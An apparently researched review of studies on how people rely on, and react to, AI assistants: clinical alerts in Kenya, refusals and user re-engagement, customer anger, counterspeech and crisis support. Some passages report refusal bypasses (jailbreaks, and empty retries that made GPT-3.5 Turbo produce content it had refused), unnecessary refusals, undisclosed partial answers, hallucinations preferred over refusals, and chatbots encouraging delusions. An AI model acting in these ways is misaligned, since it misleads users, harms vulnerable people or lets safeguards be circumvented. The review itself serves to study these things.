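Penda therefore made the second version run automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software generated the same alerts but hid them, so the researchers could see how often clinicians fixed the problems without seeing the alerts.

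At first, the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

During this later period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed the notes without knowing which group had written them. The study can't separate the benefit of faster software from that of coaching. Clinicians also knew that Penda was tracking unresolved alerts, so some may have improved their notes more than their care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

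The clinicians' opinions would have been a poor measure of how much they relied on the tool. In a survey, every respondent who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But only 36 of the 57 clinicians responded, and one visit in five still ended with an unresolved red alert.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, this time without extra incentives to use it. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Notes and treatment plans were better with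 the tool, but any benefit to patients was probably modest.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. At most 82 of those decisions could have concerned the other alerts, so at least 634 concerned good advice, which means the main problem was under-reliance.

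In both the caseworker experiment and the Kenyan trial, trained people left a lot of good advice unused. The amounts are harder to compare, because a caseworker either picks the suggested answer or doesn't, while a clinician can follow part of the advice, for example by ordering the recommended test but still prescribing the wrong drug. Clinicians fully followed 20% of alerts and at least partly followed 77%.

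More accurate chatbots led to more accurate caseworkers, but this remains untested at Penda because none of the studies there compared assistants of different accuracy. User ratings couldn't rank the assistants either, because when one version has 99.5% approval, a better one has almost no room to score higher.

### Reliance that people don't notice

Reliance is hardest to measure when a question has no agreed right answer, as with much personal advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at how much of the thinking people ask a chatbot to do. The paper uses the term "oracle" use for asking a chatbot to make a judgment, choose a course of action or write a personal message. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle request, whereas someone who asks what might make such criticism fair wants help in making the judgment.

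Researchers analysed about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. In the donated messages, oracle requests made up a growing share of personal questions between December 2022 and August 2026.

Before seeing the analysis, the 52 participants ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 correctly named their most common role. With eight roles to choose from, random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

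Participants' mistakes mostly made them look more independent than they were. The AI's most common role in the records was making decisions for the user, but participants ranked it fourth. They ranked laying out different points of view second, although it was second to last in the records. Two thirds expressed surprise at the results, and 23 said they used AI more than they would like.

Some of the mismatch could come from classification error, since the language model that sorted the messages agreed with human annotators only a little over 70% of the time. The participants were also regular users who already took personal questions to AI, so they don't represent users in general. Finally, the records show what people asked a chatbot to decide, but not how often they did what it recommended.

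Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of the Claude conversations (about one in 5,600) that a user had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

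Self-reports of checking are also hard to interpret. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they checked answers some of the time, while only 14 people said they always did. "Some of the time" could mean one answer in three or one in three hundred. In the Penn State experiment, about half of the people given an optional button for checking a health claim didn't click it.

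Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a real decision they were facing. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to an AI, compared with 11% of messages to a partner participants believed was human. The "human" was also an AI, so its style of reply may explain part of the difference. In a separate three-week study of people who chatted regularly with an AI, the share was only about 5%. The experiment is evidence that people delegate more to an AI than to a person, but the 20% figure reflects a task built around making a decision.

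### Stakes, feedback, habit and time pressure

Several differences between the laboratory and ordinary use help explain these gaps. One is that mistakes have more serious consequences in ordinary use. No client went without food aid when a caseworker answered a test question wrong, but a clinician who follows bad advice can harm a patient and is responsible for the result. This could make clinicians more cautious about all advice, including good advice.

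Higher stakes don't always make people more cautious, though. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues trusted medical answers less than gardening ones. But one of the people who donated their chat histories reported asking AI to make decisions "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life". In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Part of that difference comes from the definition of disempowerment, which concerns personal values.

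Feedback has a large effect when people get it. Participants who read a wrong answer trusted it almost as much as a right one until the researchers corrected it. Penda's clinicians got feedback from colleagues and from the tool, and they seem to have learned from it. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed for the others. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a relationship never finds out what would have happened otherwise. Experiments that reveal the right answer after every question may therefore be fairly representative of workplaces where people review decisions, but they probably overstate how well people learn how much to rely on personal advice.

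Habits take longer to form than most experiments last. A study of Penda's first assistant that ended after a month would have found it used in 4% of visits, but use eventually reached 47%. With the second version, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% later. A field experiment can therefore be as misleading as a laboratory study if it ends before people have settled into using the product.

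Time pressure can cause either kind of error. The caseworkers saw each suggestion next to the question, before they had chosen an answer. At Penda, by contrast, where the median visit in the later trial lasted 11 minutes, early versions of the alerts sometimes arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient. Ignoring the advice was then quicker than going back on what the patient had just heard. With a ready-made message to a partner, following the advice is quicker, because the user only has to press send. People in a hurry will probably do whichever takes less effort, so a laboratory study that gives them plenty of time may overstate reliance on a product like Penda's and understate it on one that writes people's messages for them.

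## How people respond when a chatbot refuses

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user has no advice to rely on, so the outcome to measure is how the user responds. They might judge the refusal fair, change the subject, reword the request and try again, or leave. Laboratory studies and usage data can each show only some of these responses.

| Response to a refusal | Can a laboratory study observe it? | Can usage data show it? |
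|---|---|---|
| Judging it fair | Yes, by asking | Rarely, unless the user comments |
| Dropping the request but staying | Only if participants can write another message | Yes |
| Rewording the request | Only if participants can write another message | Yes |
| Leaving | Hardly, because researchers pay participants to finish | Yes, but not the reason |
| Taking the request to another system | Only if the study provides one | Not from one company's records |

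*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that evaluations of refusals have mostly been user studies, in which people generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives. In the two laboratory experiments below, people rated ready-made replies, so these experiments cover only the first row of the table.

### Ratings of refusals in the laboratory

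*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of replying to a questionable request. 480 paid American participants each put eight questions to a set of chatbots, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes played either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to reuse offensively.

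In a direct refusal, the chatbot only declined. In an explained refusal, it also gave a reason, and in a redirection, it declined but offered related help. In partial compliance, it gave general information without usable detail and didn't mention that it had left anything out. In full compliance, it answered the question. The table shows average ratings on 7-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Ethical appropriateness |
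|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Participants also rated it about as transparent as a refusal with reasons (4.4 and 4.3), even though the chatbot hid that it was holding something back. So a high rating for partial compliance may come from people who think they got a complete answer.

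The style of the chatbot's reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while their motives explained about 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent.

But the figure for motive averages over replies that complied and replies that refused, and motive had opposite effects on the two, which partly cancel out. Adding up the study's regression coefficients shows that participants with a harmful motive rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate than participants with an innocent motive did, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. People therefore do seem to care whether a refusal is deserved. Zheng and colleagues infer that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, but they base this on the interaction terms alone, which are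 only part of the difference between the groups.

The questions probably made refusals look worse than they would in deployment. They all seemed harmless, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. A chatbot that refused to explain vaccines would annoy almost anyone, but many real refusals follow requests that look at least a little risky.

Explaining a refusal helps less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans read an AI system's replies to 18 factual questions and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Some replies were correct, and others were plausible but false (hallucinations). For four of the five groups, the system also refused to answer either two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason such as conflicting information. It refused because it lacked knowledge,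 not for safety reasons.

Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as common, explaining them raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that was not statistically significant. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues saw each style of refusal only once, so their ratings may overstate how much an explanation would help someone who is refused regularly.

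Participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even when the refusals came with an explanation, although they could tell to some extent that the hallucinations were less accurate than the correct answers. A company that trained a chatbot to maximise satisfaction ratings would therefore teach it to guess. When a system refused some questions, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

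### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, get replies from two AI models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. It is closer to deployment than a laboratory study because visitors choose what to ask, but many come to compare models rather than to get something done.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal was compared with an ordinary reply, it won only 4% of the time.

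Voters were slightly more forgiving when the request was risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if an automated moderation tool had flagged the prompt, and 7% if it hadn't. The tool had flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so part of the penalty was for refusals that many people would consider unnecessary. Longer ethical refusals also did better, which fits the laboratory finding that people prefer refusals that do more than say no.

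The voting format probably exaggerates the penalty for refusing. Someone who sees a refusal beside an answer knows that another model answered, while an ordinary user sees one reply and may assume that any chatbot would have refused. Votes also show which reply people prefer, but not whether they would stop using a chatbot that refused.

Some users may well switch to another model when a chatbot refuses. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model which AI model people choose and whether they make risky requests. They found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones, which allows lower-quality open-source models to compete for risky requests.

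### Measuring the effect of refusals in real conversations

Field experiments on refusals are hard to run because the company would have to deliberately answer some requests that its own policy says to refuse. An unadjusted comparison of conversations with and without refusals is misleading, since people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. In that comparison, refusals by Koala-13b, an early open model, appear to cut the share of users who continued by 21 percentage points. Adjusting for what people had asked lowers the estimate to 3 points.

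Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids both problems by using the randomness in chatbots' responses. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a near-identical prompt in another. When chance alone decides which user gets the refusal, users are in effect randomly assigned, as they would be in an experiment. The method has six steps.

1. Collect the conversations that people had with one model, and keep those in which a moderation tool gives the opening message more than a minimal risk score.
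2. Have a language model label the first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Convert each opening message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can find similar messages.
4. Record a 1 if the user sent another message after the reply and a 0 if they didn't.
5. For each conversation with a refusal, use similar conversations to predict the chance that the user would have continued after an answer. Subtract that prediction from the recorded 1 or 0.
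6. Average these differences, and correct the average for the errors that the same predictions make in similar conversations where the model did answer.

For instance, ten conversations contain the same prompt, which asks GPT-4 Turbo for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once. The user left after one of the refusals. That user's predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%, so the conversation contributes 0 − 0.29 = −0.29 to the total. The user who got the answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This suggests the predictions for this prompt are too high, so the correction adds back about 0.37.

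A single pair like this provides almost no evidence, but the data for this version of GPT-4 Turbo include 36,410 conversations, 5,943 of them with a refusal. Across all the conversations, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by an estimated 13.4 percentage points.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demo website where people could try different models in 2023. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 to mid-2025 with a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Some models appear in more than one set of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and data. Of these, 13 have enough data for a precise estimate.

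Refusals reduced re-engagement by 2.9 to 17.4 points in seven of the 13 and had no statistically distinguishable effect in the other six. The table shows examples of both results.

| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal on re-engagement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
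| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, risky conversations | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky conversations | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky conversations | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The six results without a distinguishable effect don't all mean the same thing. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that refusals could have driven some users away or kept many of them talking. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini is very narrow for about 3,000 refusals, which suggests that hardly anyone in that group continued the conversation, whatever the reply. If so, refusals had little engagement to reduce. Those 20,690 conversations also came from just 1,017 users, so they may not be typical.

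### What could go wrong with the method

The method assumes that conversations with similar opening messages don't differ in some other way that affects both whether the chatbot refuses and what the user does next. For example, a message might contain a trick for getting around the chatbot's rules (a "jailbreak") that the model responds to but the 1,024 numbers don't capture, and people who use such tricks may also be unusually persistent. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain away each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

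The labels are another source of error. Two AI judges agreed on 89% of replies. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with only the second judge's labels, the large effects for the GPT-4 models remained, but some of the smaller ones were no longer significant.

The method also can't measure how people respond to refusals that are too predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half the prompts a refusal was almost certain, which left too few comparable answers. The estimates therefore apply mainly to borderline requests, where a model is inconsistent. They provide little evidence about how users respond when a model refuses a request every time, such as one for bomb-making instructions, although a safety team may care most about those cases.

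### Does dislike predict leaving?

The laboratory ratings, Arena votes and logs mostly agree, but people's dislike of refusals only partly predicts whether they leave. In the laboratory, a direct refusal cut people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.5 to 2.5 out of 7. Even the largest estimate from the logs implies that a refusal changed whether a net one user in six or so continued.

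One reason is that many people also leave after a good answer. In the GPT-4 Turbo conversations, only about 36% to 41% of users sent another message when the model didn't refuse. Someone who wanted one paragraph and got it has no reason to stay. Other people dislike a refusal but continue because they still want the content. Laboratory participants can give a refusal a low rating without having to decide whether to continue the conversation.

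Laboratory findings may be better at predicting which refusals drive more people away. For the same GPT-4 Turbo model, shorter refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6. This fits both the Arena votes and the low ratings for direct refusals in the laboratory. But the result comes from only one model, and length is a crude proxy for the styles that Zheng and colleagues compared.

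The size of the loss also seems to depend on who the users are. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general conversations and 2.9 in the risky ones, although chance could explain that difference. A company can reasonably expect from a laboratory result that a bare refusal will lose more users than a considerate one, but it can't convert a three-point drop in ratings into a percentage of users lost. It would need its own logs to measure that percentage.

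Even those logs cover only the next message when used this way. A user might continue today's conversation and switch to another product tomorrow. Kireyev cites a study of a chatbot for banking tasks in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress.

### Why continued use is an ambiguous measure

Users who continue the conversation after a refusal have usually not accepted it. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that people sent after a refusal. In 58% of the non-empty messages, users retried or rephrased the request, and in another 20% they escalated with tactics such as jailbreaks or threats. Users tried such tactics in only 6.5% of messages after an answered request.

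The GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations are an extreme case, in which 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it frequently produced what it had just refused. These retries help explain why the estimate for this model is positive. They are counted as re-engagement, and so as users the product kept, although many were safety failures.

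Suppose that 40 in 100 users would continue after an answer and 30 in 100 after a refusal (both figures are invented). The refusal appears to reduce engagement by 10 percentage points. But if 78% of those 30 users are still pressing the same request, only about seven have moved on to something else or are complaining. The loss of satisfied users is then probably much larger than 10 points, as Kireyev points out.

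Leaving is just as hard to interpret, because a record of who sent another message doesn't show why the others left. If someone asks how to get into a partner's phone, is refused and gives up, the refusal worked. If they go to a less restrictive chatbot, the refusal protected the company but not the partner. And if the phone was actually their own, the company has turned away a customer with a legitimate problem.

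Rewarding a product team for high re-engagement would encourage it to make the chatbot refuse less, or refuse in ways that are easy to get around. A more useful record would separate harmful requests from harmless ones and retries from new topics, and would show whether users who made harmful requests eventually got the content.

### Old logs and new kinds of refusal

The public logs don't represent current products well. The LMSYS conversations are from 2023, and the newest model in WildChat is from April 2025. Both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, who may be more likely than ordinary users to treat a refusal as a challenge.

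The interface can also change how often a chatbot refuses. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the companies' own websites moderated more strictly than the programming interfaces that outside developers use. WildChat ran OpenAI's models on an outside website, so its users may have seen fewer refusals than people who made the same requests on ChatGPT.

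Refusals have also changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models they compared over time, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative.

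Li and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote, not how users reacted, and older evidence on how users would receive these replies is mixed. People in the laboratory preferred refusals that offered an alternative over bare refusals. But 70% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study gave an ethical reason, and refusals on ethical grounds did worst in the Arena.

OpenAI has moved further away from outright refusal with an approach it calls safe completion. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), training now penalises unsafe content in a reply based on its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative, instead of teaching the model which requests to answer and which to refuse. A model trained this way might respond to a question with both harmless and dangerous uses by explaining the general principle but leaving out the details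 needed to apply it.

Human and automated evaluations favoured this approach over training models to refuse, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which uses it, was safer on such requests and more helpful than its earlier model o3. The high laboratory ratings for partial compliance also support the approach. But these results concern the quality of replies, and a partial answer makes the user's next step harder to interpret. A user who asks for more detail could be a curious student or someone trying to extract what the model left out. A user who says thanks and leaves may have what they need, or may not have noticed that the answer was incomplete.

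Labeling each reply only as a refusal or not would miss most of this. Kireyev suggests that the same method could measure the effect of any feature of a reply that varies by chance. A company could therefore compare safe completions with outright refusals wherever its model gives both to near-identical prompts. But it would have to record what users asked for next, as well as whether they sent another message.

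## Calming angry, hostile or distressed people

Few studies directly measure whether AI calms people who are already angry or distressed when a conversation starts. Most measure something related, such as how customers rate the service, how many hateful posts people write afterwards, or whether experts approve of the chatbot's replies. The evidence differs so much between angry customers, hostile strangers online and users in crisis that a result about one group is a poor guide to the others.

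### Angry customers

Companies often give customer service chatbots a name and a face. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested whether this helps when the customer is angry. Their chatbots were much simpler than current ones, but the research is unusual in combining experiments with company records.

In one experiment, 197 paid participants read that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and the replacement would come too late. Some read a version with extra details meant to make them angry, such as being put on hold and passed between representatives. All participants then dealt with either a plain chatbot called "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot that had a face and wrote in the first person. Those who had read the version meant to anger them gave Jamie an average of 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Among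 those who had read the calmer version, Jamie scored slightly higher (3.44 compared with 3.16), but chance could easily explain that difference.

Crolic and colleagues' explanation is that people expect more from a human-like chatbot, and that angry people are quicker to punish one that disappoints them. In another experiment, the human-like chatbot no longer did worse when it solved the problem. When they repeated the camera experiment with a story meant to make people sad, participants rated the human-like chatbot higher, at 2.53 stars to 1.90. A company that tests its chatbot on upset customers without separating the angry from the sad could therefore miss opposite effects.

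The field evidence comes from 461,689 chats with a European mobile phone company's chatbot in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot always had a name and a cartoon face, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a version without them. Instead, they took a customer's use of its name as a sign of treating it like a person, and measured anger by counting angry words. Among customers who used angry words, those who also used the name gave lower ratings. Among the rest, using the name made no detectable difference.

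The records show an effect in the same direction as the experiment, but they are weak evidence. The result was only just statistically significant, and at most about 3% of chats included the name. Only 7.5% of chats got a rating, which Crolic and colleagues tried to correct for statistically. Angry customers might also use the name sarcastically after a chat has gone wrong, so its use could be a result of dissatisfaction rather than its cause.

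Most newer field studies give AI to the human agents who answer customers. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, describes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of an AI assistant used by 5,179 support agents. Customer sentiment improved, and newer and less skilled agents benefited most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another field study, which attributes a similar improvement to agents writing more empathetic, informative and solution-focused messages.

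Ni and colleagues ran a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Many of the customers were probably already annoyed, since people reach a human agent there only after trying a chatbot. Alibaba randomly gave some agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Customers of those agents got faster service and gave higher ratings, but they were about as likely as other customers to return with the same problem within three days. For agents whose ratings had been highest before the experiment, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts, perhaps because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

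Customers also wrote shorter messages and more brief replies such as "OK" when the agent had the assistant. The agents were writing more of the conversation, which left customers less to type whatever their mood. Software that scores transcripts for hostility might therefore count the change as calming even if customers were just as angry.

These field studies can't confirm or contradict the camera experiment, because they tested AI that helped a person, not a chatbot dealing with the customer alone. The difference may matter for empathy. In the University of South Florida experiments, a chatbot's expressions of empathy could make customers' reactions worse, while customers seem to have responded well to more empathetic messages from human agents. No one seems to have run a matched comparison that tests the same chatbot on both induced and real anger and measures how angry people are afterwards.

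### Why anger is hard to reproduce in a study

Before the camera experiment, Crolic and colleagues asked 50 other people how angry each story would make them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The angry version averaged 6.06 and the supposedly neutral one 5.46, so the experiment compared two fairly similar levels of annoyance. These people were also predicting how they would feel, and someone can recognise that a broken camera is annoying without being annoyed. No participant had lost a camera or a holiday photo.

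The simulated chat gave people few ways to express anger, because it consisted largely of drop-down menus and always ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch. A real customer can swear, demand a manager, cancel the contract or close the window.

Forced exposure also keeps people in the data who would have left a real chat, while company ratings come only from customers who chose to give one. Laboratory and company averages could therefore differ even if the chatbot had the same effect on everyone.

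Researchers can't ethically make people furious, so they often have someone act the part. Language models are also unreliable at playing angry people. The simulated customers in τ-bench were too polite, but *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that when models imitated particular social media users, with those users' own posts as examples, nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the user's typical post. A tester therefore can't correct for simulation by assuming that real people are always ruder than simulated ones.

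### Hostile exchanges online

AI could make online arguments less hostile by helping people reword their messages. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,574 people, each paired with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person alternative wordings that restated the partner's point, acknowledged it as legitimate or were simply more polite. Participants accepted two thirds of the suggestions. The tool improved how people rated the conversation and made them more willing to respect their opponents' views, especially among the partners of those who had it. It didn't change participants' positions on gun regulation, which it wasn't designed to do.

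This report counts Argyle and colleagues' experiment as a laboratory study, though they call it a field experiment. Its participants had agreed to talk to an opponent, whereas someone insulting a stranger may not want help being polite. Even among these participants, only 44% were in chats that lasted the full intended length.

There seems to be no matched field experiment on rewording, only indirect evidence. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found slightly lower hostility in Reddit comments after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean users became more civil, since text can't show whether attitudes changed. Hostility also fell in comments that software classified as written by humans, perhaps because norms on the site shifted or because the software missed comments that people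 had polished with AI.

The other approach is counterspeech, replying to a hateful or toxic post to challenge it. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,800 paid raters judged AI replies to toxic political comments on Reddit. Raters thought replies that drew on the earlier conversation, and in some cases also on the user's past comments, were somewhat more likely to persuade the user than replies based on the toxic comment alone. Which version was significantly better depended on how much context the raters saw. Four other versions, which used retrained models, got worse ratings than the basic replies.

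Cima and colleagues stress that they measured perceived persuasiveness. The raters guessed how someone else would react, and that person never saw the reply.

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a preregistered field experiment on X that randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hateful content to one of four kinds of reply or to no reply, and tracked them for two weeks. People wrote the generic replies in advance, while Llama 3 tailored replies to each post. Both the generic and the tailored replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation.

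| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Generic warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about a tenth, after adjustment for users' earlier behaviour. Users who got tailored warnings wrote an average of 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got generic ones.

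The tailored warning mostly failed rather than backfired, since people who got it posted about as much hate as people who got no reply. The clearest sign of harm is that tailored empathy made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post than no reply did.

The findings are also fragile. Bär and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the control group and six between tailored and generic replies. Four of the 18 were statistically significant, all fairly narrowly, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of authorship, because people wrote all the generic messages and AI wrote all the tailored ones. Users may have disliked feeling lectured by a machine.

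Before the experiment, Bär and colleagues asked 500 people online to judge the warnings. The respondents recognised the AI's messages as warnings as often as the human ones. A platform relying on that survey might have expected both kinds to work equally well on X.

The results from Cima and colleagues and from Bär and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies use "generic" differently. Cima and colleagues' generic reply is an AI's answer to a particular toxic comment, which Bär and colleagues call tailored. Cima and colleagues' laboratory study therefore suggests that more context can improve onlookers' opinion of an AI reply, but it didn't compare such replies with a ready-made warning.

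Other field evidence is more favourable to empathy. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic Twitter messages, and found that encouraging people to take a minority group's perspective reduced hate speech. Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile, which could explain why their empathetic messages had less effect than earlier ones. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, concludes that findings about whether counterspeech works depend heavily on the study's design and outcome measure, and on who is speaking and to whom.

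A conversation might work better than a single reply. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk privately with a chatbot. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. Depending on the version, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged people to reflect.

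About 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree while talking to the chatbot, and with some versions as many as 38% did. Some hostility appeared in 21% of conversations. But Foote and colleagues found no significant difference in toxic behaviour over the following month between people who had talked to a chatbot and a control group who had agreed to take part but had no conversation.

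The intervention would have looked successful if the study had ended with the transcripts, and might have looked successful without a control group. Foote and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than two thirds of the accounts that posted extremely toxic content did so only occasionally, so people contacted just after an outburst will tend to behave better the next month even without an intervention.

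The experiment could have missed a small effect, but one that small would help a platform little. If a better chatbot halved toxic posting among the 12% of invited people who respond, toxic posting by everyone invited would fall by 6%, assuming that those who respond post as much toxic content on average as those who don't. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because participants with a more hostile history were less likely to have a positive conversation.

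### Users in crisis

Researchers can't induce a suicidal crisis or a delusion, so laboratory evidence on distress comes mainly from written test conversations and ratings of replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which crowdworkers rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than therapists', and tests in which chatbots responded inappropriately to people seeking therapy, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking. The same reply can seem empathetic and be inappropriate, since agreeing with someone's delusion can sound kind.

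Some studies measure how people feel. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used an AI chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. But people who join a trial to get treatment are in a different position from someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot that planes are stealing their thoughts.

The closest thing to a matched comparison is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports test results alongside estimates from real use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. It updated the model on 3 October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts.

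OpenAI reports the share of replies that met its standards on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each category. The table shows failure rates instead, to make the tests easier to compare with real use.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the automated test, before and after | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% |
| Reduction on the automated test | 89% | 61% |
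| Estimated reduction in real use | 65% | 65% |
| Reduction as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% |

All the improvements seen in testing also appeared in real use. They were similar in size for suicide and self-harm, but for psychosis and mania the improvement was larger in the test. One likely reason is that OpenAI chose test conversations that tend to make the model fail, which left more room for improvement. The clinicians' figures aren't directly comparable, because they measure progress from GPT-4o, an older model. The estimate for suicide and self-harm in real use also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

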